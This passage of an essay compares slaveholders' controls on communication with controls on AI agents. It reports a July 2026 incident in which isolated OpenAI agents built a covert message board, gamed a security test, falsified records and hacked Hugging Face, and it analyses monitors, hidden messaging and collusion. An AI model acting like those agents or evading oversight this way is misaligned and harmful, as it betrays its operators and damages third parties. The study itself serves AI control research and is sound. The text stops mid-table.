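Du Bois interpreted the flight as a general strike. He argued that about half a million people stopped working for Confederate planters and took their labor to the Union army, and that this decided the war. In his account, they objected to the terms on which they had worked and left in order to "stop the economy of the plantation system." They were not just tired of work, since they kept coming to the Union camps even though conditions there were often terrible.

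If he is right, the flight was itself a revolt, not just a substitute for one, and it was many times larger than the revolt in Saint-Domingue. It began during a war, under laws meant to prevent people from acting together.

The essay *DuBois’s “General Strike”* accepts that the transfer of labor was essential to the Union's victory but disputes much of the rest of Du Bois's account. The Union army never reached most enslaved people, as Du Bois acknowledged. Most strikes over pay and conditions took place where the Union was already in control, often on the plantations where the strikers had been enslaved. The essay also disputes Du Bois's portrayal of the Union's leaders as surprised by the flight. Antislavery politicians had predicted it for decades, and within months of the first escapes Congress had passed a law to take enslaved workers from owners who used them to support the rebellion.

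The essay also finds that Du Bois contradicted himself on timing. In some passages enslaved people wait until they know the army will protect them, and in others their arrival forces the army to decide whether to protect them. The difference matters here because people who fled without a promise of protection were less afraid of force than people who waited for one. Both groups came to Fort Monroe. The first three men took a risk, since the federal government had always sided with slaveholders, and hundreds followed once the army had protected them.

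Nothing in that sequence required a common plan. Du Bois quotes an observer who saw "no plan in this exodus, no Moses to lead it." People may have joined because they saw others go, as in Granovetter's crowd, or each family may simply have heard that the fort was safe. Either way, "general strike" describes the flight's effect on the Confederacy well, but not as well how people organized it.

Du Bois may have understated the disruption on plantations beyond the army's reach. The essay says he overlooked evidence that it was widespread, and HistoryNet's *A landmark study gave African Americans credit for being important actors* mentions slowdowns on farms and plantations. The departure of white men therefore probably made enslaved people bolder, though not to the point of a large revolt. Many were willing to fight once they had weapons and an army behind them. By Du Bois's count, the people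 who left the plantations eventually supplied 200,000 Union soldiers.

### Keeping revolts local

A defender of the controls could accept all this and still give them some credit, because slaveholders could concentrate their forces only while a revolt stayed local. Suppose a colony can send out 1,000 armed men, and 100 people on each of twenty estates are willing to revolt. If the estates rise one at a time, the troops outnumber the rebels ten to one in every fight. If all twenty rise on the same night, the troops face 2,000 rebels and have to leave most of them unopposed while attacking the first estate. Laws that kept people from agreeing on a night would have made the same 1,000 men far more effective.

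Jamaica's revolt of 1831 to 1832 fits this argument. The Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* reports that it spread over 750 square miles and involved more than 60,000 people, though other accounts support a figure of 20,000. The rebels defeated the parish militias, which a revolt on a single estate could hardly have done. But they lost to regular troops and the Royal Navy, which could bring in men and weapons from outside the area in revolt.

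The 1816 revolt in Barbados fits it less well. It was widespread, but the rebels still lost quickly because they had few guns and no mountains to retreat to. A white resident wrote that June that colonists held the West Indies by a "very precarious tenure – that of military strength only."

Controls on communication may also have made armed force more frightening. Someone who expects only twenty neighbors to join a revolt has good reason to expect death, but might think the revolt could win if they expected twenty thousand. Genovese says enslaved people in the Old South judged revolt to be suicidal, and that judgment depended on how many others they thought would join as well as on how many white men had guns. Laws that kept them from learning who else was willing could have made the odds look worse than they were.

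Preventing enslaved people from planning across estates probably made little difference in the South, because even if all of them had risen at once, they would have faced a larger and much better armed white population. It could have mattered a great deal in Jamaica, where the garrison could not have been on every estate at once. But people there still planned across many estates in 1760 and 1831, and both times the slaveholders needed soldiers to defeat them.

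## AI agents that were meant to be isolated: the OpenAI incident of July 2026

Companies also try to stop AI agents that are supposed to work alone from communicating. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another, shared ways to cheat on a security test, and broke into another company's systems. Investigators could read most of what these agents wrote, including their reasoning, so the evidence is much more complete than for any conspiracy among enslaved people.

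### Agents and instances

An AI agent receives a written task, writes out some reasoning, uses a software tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. It repeats these steps until it submits an answer or uses up the computing budget set by its operator. An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model. A company can run many instances of the same model at once, each with its own task, and each has no information about what the others are doing unless something passes between them.

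Operators run thousands of instances at once to save time, and because one attempt is little evidence of how often a model succeeds. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, which had 898 tasks. In each, an agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. Assigning 25 instances to each task would require 22,450 in total. In the experiments that began on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of instances, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

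Agents are *isolated* if none can send anything to another. OpenAI intended these agents to be fully isolated, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

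OpenAI's technical report suggests that the company had mainly worried about agents reaching outside networks rather than one another. All the risks it lists for the test environment involve outside access. Each agent worked in a separate closed environment, but all of them got software packages from the same internal service.

### How the agents found one another

Agents had already used that service to communicate. According to OpenAI, in May an agent in training left a note there asking others to upload a file it needed but could not reach. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On June 27 a security alert led staff to this improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand that the board existed or why it mattered.

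Heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the service on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and tightened access before testing resumed on July 7. Within a day, agents found a new way to leave each other messages.

The main message board began late on July 8, when an agent asked for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its reasoning. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of roughly 58 each.

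About 95 percent of the agents in the later attack were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly. Agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense alone. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents had a shared context because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

Most of the agents never used the board. If OpenAI ran at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used it were at most 6 percent of them. Agents with very hard tasks, which had a reason to look for a way around their isolation, were the most likely to take part. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.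 Agents that worked longer, and so had more time to find a way around their isolation, also tended to be more likely to take part.

### How they divided the work

Within hours, the agents had a general way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer. They spent most of the next few days trying to get around that check, partly by falsifying records of their own actions. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

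About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived with a much larger budget. The founder gave its notes to the new agent, which began assigning work to others. While it was active, the new agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents that the investigators examined, nine had received work that traced back to it.

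The agents were less centralized than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggests. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and many joined projects without orders. The agents developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan, but these rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

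Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. The agents thought its systems might contain clues about the scoring. On July 10 one of them found working login details for the site, and early the next morning it found a way to reach private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the board soon took part, and about 700 took part in all. They copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems.

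Early on July 12, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs, but do not know what. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the agents' experiments could fail and ruin the task of the agent that ran them, while any useful result would go to the other agents. Despite this collective action problem, Wijk and colleagues found little sign of agents trying to profit from others' work without contributing.

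The coordinating agent assigned recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. On July 9, one volunteer announced a test that might crash it and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning against repeating the test. Later that day, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, probably because of another experiment.

Many volunteers thought they had little to lose. Agents that had already seen a reverse-engineered answer to their task expected the imagined check to disqualify them whatever they did. One such agent still had a very large budget and hesitated before reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that had invented one kind of risky experiment called off its own because the danger to its task seemed to outweigh the likely benefit to others. The agents' willingness to help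 did change what they did, but those that expected to fail anyway had the least to lose by helping.

OpenAI attributes this cooperation to training. Its models learn to divide work among several agents using an official tool, and OpenAI had trained the internal model specifically to persist and to collaborate. When the company reviewed past training, it found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels even when the tool was switched off, and that training had then reinforced this behavior. In one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that OpenAI had tried to isolate agents it had also taught to seek each other's help. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training, so they cannot confirm the explanation.

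### What the agents were after

The investigators had to infer the agents' aims from their written reasoning. They had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as seeking information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 as showing a broader interest in shared equipment or login details, and 21 as trying to help other agents. An agent could have more than one label. Learning about the scoring seemed to be the main reason for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent.

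OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. The other account fits the timing better, because the agents could produce answers before they attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a statement from METR and Redwood that nearly all the agents' effort had gone into convincing the scorer that they had obtained those answers legitimately.

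The agents were trying to pass a test by forbidden means, and they harmed another company because they expected its data to help. None of the motives they reported was freedom or resistance to OpenAI. They often planned how to get past automated security checks but rarely wrote about deceiving people. Exceptions included an agent that gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description.

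### Refusals and warnings

Many agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused entirely. It concluded that another agent was uploading malicious data and that it should stay away. A second agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen login details. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the third agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email was apparently the one that had found the login details and the first way into Hugging Face.

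These examples are not a full count. At most 53 of the 533 agents on the board held back from the attack at first, and some of those 53 may have been busy with other work. The investigators studied only agents that had used the board, so their figures probably miss any that noticed it but didn't use it.

No agent is known to have alerted a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions, and found between three and six cases (less than half a percent) in which an agent considered it. One agent reasoned that reporting exposed login details was not its task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, treating the other agents as the proper authority.

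### How far the investigation can be trusted

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, including the period it covered, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the records the investigators saw dated from July 7 or later. They could not examine the message boards of May, how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or what agents did to OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information, and it allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

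METR and Redwood took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They still stand by their findings.

They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the second visit their transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity, but by the third they covered a little over 90 percent. To check this, they picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and found it for 93.

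Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far too much for three people to read in six days. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. They made mistakes, including reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its conduct look better than it was. The investigators did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. The message count, which came mostly from simple text searches, is therefore more reliable than the figures on motives or on how many agents thought of warning someone.

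Some readers argued online that the investigators should have insisted on covering the period when the coordination first arose, or withdrawn. This is a strong objection to any explanation of why the agents behaved as they did, but a weaker one to the account of July 8 to 13, because the investigators eventually had most of the records for those days. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail or to admit outside researchers. If the investigators had refused the terms, there might have been no independent account.

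### OpenAI's report and what happened afterward

OpenAI published its report on August 26, the same day as the outside investigation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the report contained almost none of the models' reasoning. Forlini noted that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. The outside investigation partly fills that gap. It found that OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended flaw and had warned them that other methods would fail.

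OpenAI's report covers events that the outside investigators could not examine. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the shared service. They used it to regain administrator access to the service, and from there reached other parts of OpenAI's systems. Stopping the earlier agents had not removed what they had written, so the later agents did not have to start again.

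An alert that day led OpenAI to the cause. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a worried customer, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence of their involvement on July 20 and disclosed it on July 21. It then shut down the family of internal models, and has since tightened isolation and begun monitoring agents' reasoning much more widely.

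OpenAI argues that its public products are safer than the test setup, which ran without many of the usual safeguards. In early experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product cut agents' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99 percent. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This assessment is encouraging, but OpenAI made it already knowing what to look for. Staff had also received an alert in June, traced it to the message board and let the test continue.

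## Which historical controls have counterparts for AI agents

OpenAI relied mainly on isolation to keep its test agents from working together, and the agents found one another within a day. Slaveholders' bans on contact didn't stop all communication either, but slaveholders also had other controls. An operator of AI agents could use some version of most of those controls. How well each would work depends on why the original succeeded or failed, and whether the same conditions hold for software.

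### What collusion means here

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines AI collusion as "unwanted cooperation between AI systems." This is broader than the usual meaning in economics and law, where collusion is generally secret cooperation at someone else's expense, often illegal, between parties that would otherwise compete, such as firms that fix prices. The paper's definition requires none of these features. Simple pricing programs, such as those that appear to have learned to keep German gasoline prices high, may have no intentions, and existing law may not cover them. AI agents may also have compatible aims from the start, and so no rivalry.

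Price-fixing rings are fragile because each firm can earn more by undercutting the others, as were conspiracies among enslaved people because each person was safer leaving the risk to others. Hammond and colleagues call agents "jointly misaligned" when they share an aim their operator would reject. Such agents may have no incentive to undercut one another or to leave the risk to others.

Under this definition, what counts as collusion depends on the operator's wishes. An agent may leave notes for other agents in a database provided for that purpose, but it is colluding if it leaves the same notes on a server that exists to supply software. Detecting collusion therefore requires knowing which channels the operator has approved, as well as what the messages contain.

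A *control protocol* is a set of rules meant to keep the use of AI models safe even if the models work against their operator. The rules typically cover what each model may access, who or what checks its work, and what happens when a check raises an alarm. Slaveholders similarly wrote their codes assuming that enslaved people would act against them given the chance. Many AI safety proposals have one model check another, which could fail if the two models collude.

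### The argument from history

The history of slave revolts supports an argument about AI agents with three premises:

1. Bans on contact failed where work required contact.
2. Exposure by informers and the power to respond with force did more to prevent revolts than the bans did.
3. Deployments of many AI agents resemble slaveholding economies in these respects.

If all three are true, operators should not rely on isolation alone.

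The best evidence that bans on contact failed comes from Barbados and Saint-Domingue, where drivers, coachmen and other trusted workers spread plans between estates. But slaveholders may never have enforced the bans consistently, because each owner profited from exceptions. A company that runs all its own agents can apply one rule to every agent, so its ban might succeed.

That is a serious objection, but companies have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Some of their staff want results and others worry about security, and in June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert had led to the message board. Another company's agents have also found each other. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the UK AI Security Institute reported that instances of Anthropic's model Mythos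 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

The premise about force has good support, but there is strong evidence that informers helped to prevent a large revolt only in Virginia in 1800. The effect of informers is also hard to separate from that of the bans, because a ban that slows planning gives informers more time. If each of 100 recruits had a 0.1 percent chance of reporting a plan in any given week, and they could meet freely and rise within a week, the chance of exposure would be about 10 percent. If a ban on meetings stretched the planning to ten weeks, the chance would be 63 percent. The records would show that an informer exposed the plan, even though the ban had made exposure much more likely. Leaky isolation may be useful to an operator for the same reason, if it slows agents down by more than the few hours OpenAI's agents needed to fill their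 message board.

The premise that AI deployments resemble slaveholding economies is the most doubtful, because much AI work needs no contact between agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares a team of 45 agents that shared a forum while searching 15 software projects for security flaws with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for the separate agents. But the team generated about four times as much text, and roughly half of its finds lay outside the core code that the separate agents were told to search. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at about the same rate for the amount of text generated. Isolating the agents therefore made little difference to efficiency on the part of the job that the researchers could divide in advance.

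Other jobs require contact between agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 of Anthropic's agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In an earlier project on the same theorem, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of what the others had done.

The agents in OpenAI's test didn't need contact with one another to do their job, but isolation failed because they all drew software from the same service. In Saint-Domingue, the market at Cap Français had likewise brought together people whose work on the estates kept them apart. The premise about contact must therefore cover shared supplies as well as shared work. With that change the argument holds, but its conclusion is modest, and Anthropic reached it without drawing on history. Martin writes that "no single layer of defense is sufficient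 to contain a team of agents." History is more useful for judging which other layers are worth adding.

### Limits on access

The counterpart of a pass is a permission that lets an agent use certain files, networks or services. Passes worked badly because patrols rarely met travelers, owners signed them freely, and the economy depended on people traveling.

Software removes the first of these weaknesses, because a computer can check every request an agent makes. Each agent in the Fermat project worked in its own environment, which had no internet access and connected to the outside only through a single gateway. An automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect.

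People still grant permission too freely. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used to ask its user for permission at each step. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93 percent of these requests. The high rate may only mean that most requests were harmless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. It now has software approve the safer actions. Software doesn't get tired, but it still makes mistakes. If a checker catches 99 percent of harmful requests and its errors are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one of a hundred harmful requests.

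Access also tends to widen because it is profitable, just as slaveholders let skilled enslaved people travel because they could collect their wages. In the same article, Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. By 2026 such access was routine and Anthropic's developers were more productive. Anthropic thinks that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while wider access has increased the damage a failure could do. AI agents' permissions are much better enforced than the passes required by the slave codes, but they grant more access each year.

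### Shared memory and group work

Bans on assembly failed largely because slaveholders wanted many of the things that brought enslaved people together, including markets, worship and a rested workforce. The closest counterpart for AI agents is a ban on shared memory, meaning any place where they can leave information for one another.

Such a ban would have ended the Fermat project. Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove, with one agent leading 999 helpers, and provided a shared database where the agents claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work. They also combined their proofs in a shared store of code. If the agents had been unable to see one another's work, they would have duplicated much of it. The earlier project took 11 days with dozens of agents and a researcher directing them, but the two projects' times aren't directly comparable because the new team started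 with 47 results from the old proof.

Missouri required law officers to attend services led by Black preachers, but the officers could hear only the sermon, not what people said on the way home. An operator can do better by providing the place where agents communicate and recording everything there. In the Fermat project, a second monitor later reviewed every action the team took. Anderson argues that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each member seems safe. A monitor that reads one agent's record at a time may therefore miss problems that appear only when the records are read together.

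A supervised meeting place is useful only if agents don't also have an unsupervised one. An approved channel might make them less inclined to look for another, but the Fermat project did not test this. Its agents had a task they could complete and permission to cooperate on it, whereas many of OpenAI's agents had an impossible task and no such permission.

Operators can also reduce agents' need for contact by giving them separate parts of the work. The Code Noir had a crude version of this, allowing enslaved people with the same owner to meet but not those from different estates. When Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a computer game, agents running two of its newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, mostly avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. The games were bad, so this is weak evidence that agents can complete a complex project without close cooperation.

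### Messages that people cannot read

Operators cannot usefully copy the bans on writing, because AI agents do nearly everything by producing text. Operators instead need people to be able to read what agents send one another. The closest historical parallel to messages they cannot read is Salvador in 1835, where hardly any white official could read the rebels' Arabic papers.

Literacy laws could do little to stop plots because enslaved people could still talk. Anything AI agents send, by contrast, passes through a computer that can keep a copy, but a copy helps only if someone can understand it. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which one language model hid a message in ordinary-looking text for another to decode, while an equally capable model monitored them. Without special training, GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the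 older GPT-3.5. Far stronger models now exist, so those rates probably understate what agents can do. However, the experimenters had told the models to hide messages, so the result doesn't show whether agents would do so uninstructed.

One defense is to have software reword each message to remove any code hidden in the wording while keeping the meaning. It is unclear how reliably this works. Research has found that watermarks, hidden marks that identify text as machine-written, survive rewording surprisingly well.

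OpenAI's agents made little effort to hide the content of their messages from people. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. They signed 429 messages, and anyone could still read the text. The agents' messages were hard to understand because they were extremely terse. Wijk and colleagues could not work out what some phrases meant even when they could read the agents' private reasoning. Anderson expects that training agents to cooperate within tight limits on length will make their messages harder to interpret. If so, an operator that wants readable messages may have to allow longer ones.

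### Mixing different models

Mixing enslaved people of different origins kept them from talking to each other only until they learned a common language through their work. AI models start with no language barrier, since all the leading ones can read and write English and the same programming languages. OpenAI's two models used the message board together without apparent difficulty.

Mixing models could still help in another way, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of the code the same name. A situation that leads one copy to misbehave may lead hundreds of others to do the same. Different models are less predictable as a group. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compares how three Anthropic models responded in security tests to signs that a supposedly simulated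 target was real. Opus 4.7 recognized that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noticed the signs but reasoned its way back to thinking it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Three models are too few to show that mixing models makes a team safer, and adding a cautious model does not remove the reckless ones. The case for using a different model as a monitor is stronger. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of problems will together miss only 1 percent if their mistakes are independent, but still 10 percent if they are copies that always make the same mistakes. Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models, a practice he says is less common than using a different model from the same family.

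Giving agents conflicting instructions may damage their work without reliably preventing collusion. In a related test, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested began sabotaging their rivals, for example by disabling their accounts. But in 98 percent of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, the copies eventually agreed to a truce.

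### Agents that report on other agents

Informers exposed plots because recruits decided separately whether to talk, stood to gain by talking and had somebody to tell. These conditions were poorly met in the July 2026 attack, in which no agent is known to have alerted a human. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a half percent chance of alerting one, the chance of at least one report would have been 99.8 percent. Either the agents were much less willing than that, or they did not decide independently. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, so many may in effect have made a single decision. Adding participants, which made human plots easier to expose, may therefore do little to expose collusion among copies.

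Anderson's further explanation is that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents there were those with the least reason to object. If he is right, an operator would do better to look for informers among agents that see signs of collusion from outside.

An operator can make reporting easier by giving agents a direct way to reach a person. OpenAI's agents did not think they had one. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models would use such a channel to report themselves. It gave models tools to open and close channels to human and AI monitors, and an open channel carried the model's own account of its misbehavior. Models tended to choose the least strict monitor, and those least disposed to report switched monitoring off more often. Willingness to report varied between models, so an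 operator could test for it before choosing a model. But reporting oneself is closer to confessing than to informing, and a model might be more willing to report others.

Some evidence suggests that agents will turn to people for help. In many of the truces in Anthropic's rewriting experiment, the agents explained the conflict in writing and asked for a human to step in. They had a reason to ask, since their instructions were incompatible and only a person could change them, but an agent that benefits from collusion does not have that reason.

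A model used to report on another may also fail to recognize misconduct. When Wijk and colleagues had a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol summarize one agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code, the copy never clearly said that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the summary, suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the behavior was, because other agents on the board had approved it. The investigators found no sign that either copy was protecting the agent on purpose, but an operator who relies on such reports is about as badly off when a model honestly misses a problem as when it lies.

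Operators could train agents to report one another by rewarding them for it, but rewards produced false accusations in Antigua and probably in Charleston. Unlike the courts there, AI operators can compare an accusation with a record of what the accused agent did. But an operator with thousands of agents would probably leave much of the checking to other AI models. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a model had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made the right choice about 85 percent of the time, but the company's Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent.

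It also matters whom an agent tells. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong answer, while facts known only to individual members pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A lone agent that warns its peers may therefore fail to persuade them, for example on a message board where hundreds of agents are already pursuing the same plan. Anthropic notes that human courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and that AI agents do not yet have comparable institutions.

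### The power to stop a run

Armed force prevented revolts mainly where slaveholders had enough men nearby and rebels had nowhere to retreat. In one way, an operator has far more power over an AI agent, because the operator can end a run at once without a fight. The operator can also stop a single action before it happens, as the classifier in the Fermat project did, whereas a militia could respond only after people had risen or somebody had warned it.

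That power depends on noticing the problem, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The operator also has to control the machines involved. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's rented computing space and used it as a base, which briefly gave them something like the maroons' refuge in the mountains. Hugging Face had to ask the hosting company to shut them out. After Hugging Face also canceled their login details, some of the remaining agents noted that they had lost access and decided to wait.

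Over time, stopping runs could leave the most covert and persistent groups of colluding agents in place. Anderson argues that anything that shuts down such groups will tend to have this effect. This is plausible if something of a group survives the shutdown, such as its messages or its influence on later training, but if the operator removes both, nothing remains to be selected.

The premise about force also assumes that the people in charge will keep control of it. *al-Mamluk Takeover*, a humorous but historically detailed essay by anchovyhouse, compares AI to the Mamluks, who seized power in Egypt. Muslim rulers bought Mamluks abroad as boys, mostly from Turkic peoples, converted them to Islam and trained them for ten to fifteen years as elite soldiers. Their owners freed them after training and gave them land, which went back to the state when they died. According to the essay, Egypt's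 sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought a thousand such boys in the thirteenth century and housed them together on an island in the Nile. They helped defeat a French crusade that landed in 1249. After al-Salih died, his son threatened to purge their commanders, and in May 1250 the Mamluks killed him. Mamluks then ruled Egypt and Syria for 267 years.

The essay presents this as a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems want what their makers want, and concludes that loyalty at the start may not last. It says little about controls on communication, because al-Salih never tried to keep the Mamluks apart. He relied on their training and gratitude, and he needed them to fight as a group. In a footnote, the essay warns against concluding that deploying AI agents is like owning slave soldiers.

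The Mamluk case bears on who has the power to respond to a revolt. Virginia's governor could call out a white militia against Gabriel, but al-Salih's son had no comparable force against the Mamluks, because they were his best soldiers. AI companies are not in his position as long as people can still shut down the machines. They would come closer to it if they depended on AI agents both to detect misconduct by other agents and to decide when to stop them.

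## Where the comparison breaks down

Slaveholders restricted contact because people who could not communicate could hardly plan a revolt together. Copies of one AI model may not need to communicate to act together, because they often make the same choice on their own.

### Matching without a message

Suppose two people in separate rooms each write down a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. If both pick at random, they win one time in a hundred. People often do better, because many choose 1, 50 or 100 and expect the other person to do the same. Economists call an option that stands out to everyone involved a *focal point*. Enslaved rebels used focal points when they picked a Sunday or the end of the Christmas holiday for a revolt, but they still had to talk beforehand to learn who was willing to join.

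In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the aim was to choose the same answer as a partner, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer sometimes depended on culture. Pairing models from the same family helped because their answers varied less, but letting a model reason for longer did not.

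Copies of a single model can be very good at matching each other's answers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models tasks such as naming a letter or a city. When matching answers were rewarded, two copies of the same model agreed 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 31 percent for two people. Two copies cannot match more often than the share of copies that give the most popular answer, so in a group of 1,000 copies, at least 720 on average would give the same answer without communicating. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies did, but still more often than people.

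Isolation is a weaker control over AI agents than it was over enslaved people, because copies of the same model may act alike without communicating. If hundreds of copies come across the same loophole, they may all use it without exchanging any messages that someone could discover. A copy that an operator assigns to check another's work might also guess which faults to ignore on the other's behalf.

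But the experimenters had told their subjects that they had a partner and what would earn the reward, while an isolated agent at work may know neither. Copies are also bad at choosing differently. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded pairs for giving different answers, two copies still gave the same one 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for two people. At those rates, if ten copies tried to take separate jobs without talking, about 12 of the 45 pairs would clash, compared with about two among ten people. Isolation should therefore still hinder schemes like that of OpenAI's agents, which used their message board to assign jobs and share login details that one of them had found.

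### Sellers that keep prices high

Economists have long studied how competitors can coordinate without communicating. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market in which four sellers each pay 1.00 to supply a unit. If each sets the best price for itself given what the others charge, all four charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 a round. If all charge 2.05, as a monopolist would, each earns 0.20. One seller can then cut its price to 1.50 and earn 0.34, a gain of 0.14. But if the others then drop to 1.33 and the price cutter has to follow, it earns 0.08 a round instead of 0.20, and after two such rounds it has lost more than it gained. Sellers that expect this response can therefore keep their prices high without any agreement.

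Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that fairly simple programs learn to behave this way by trial and error. The programs charged more than the competitive price, punished a price cut with a period of low prices, and then gradually raised prices again. Lee cites other economists who have argued that prices in some such experiments stay high only because the programs haven't tried enough alternatives.

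Language models can do the same without practicing first. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that models instructed to maximize long-run profit quickly reached prices above the competitive level. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the three researchers looked for the cause by inserting worries about price wars into the models' written reasoning, and prices rose. Reasoning about undercutting rivals was associated with lower prices.

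Such coordination can be fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran markets with agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximize profit over a long period and "short-sighted" ones to focus on immediate profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0 percent |
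| Two patient agents | 22 percent |
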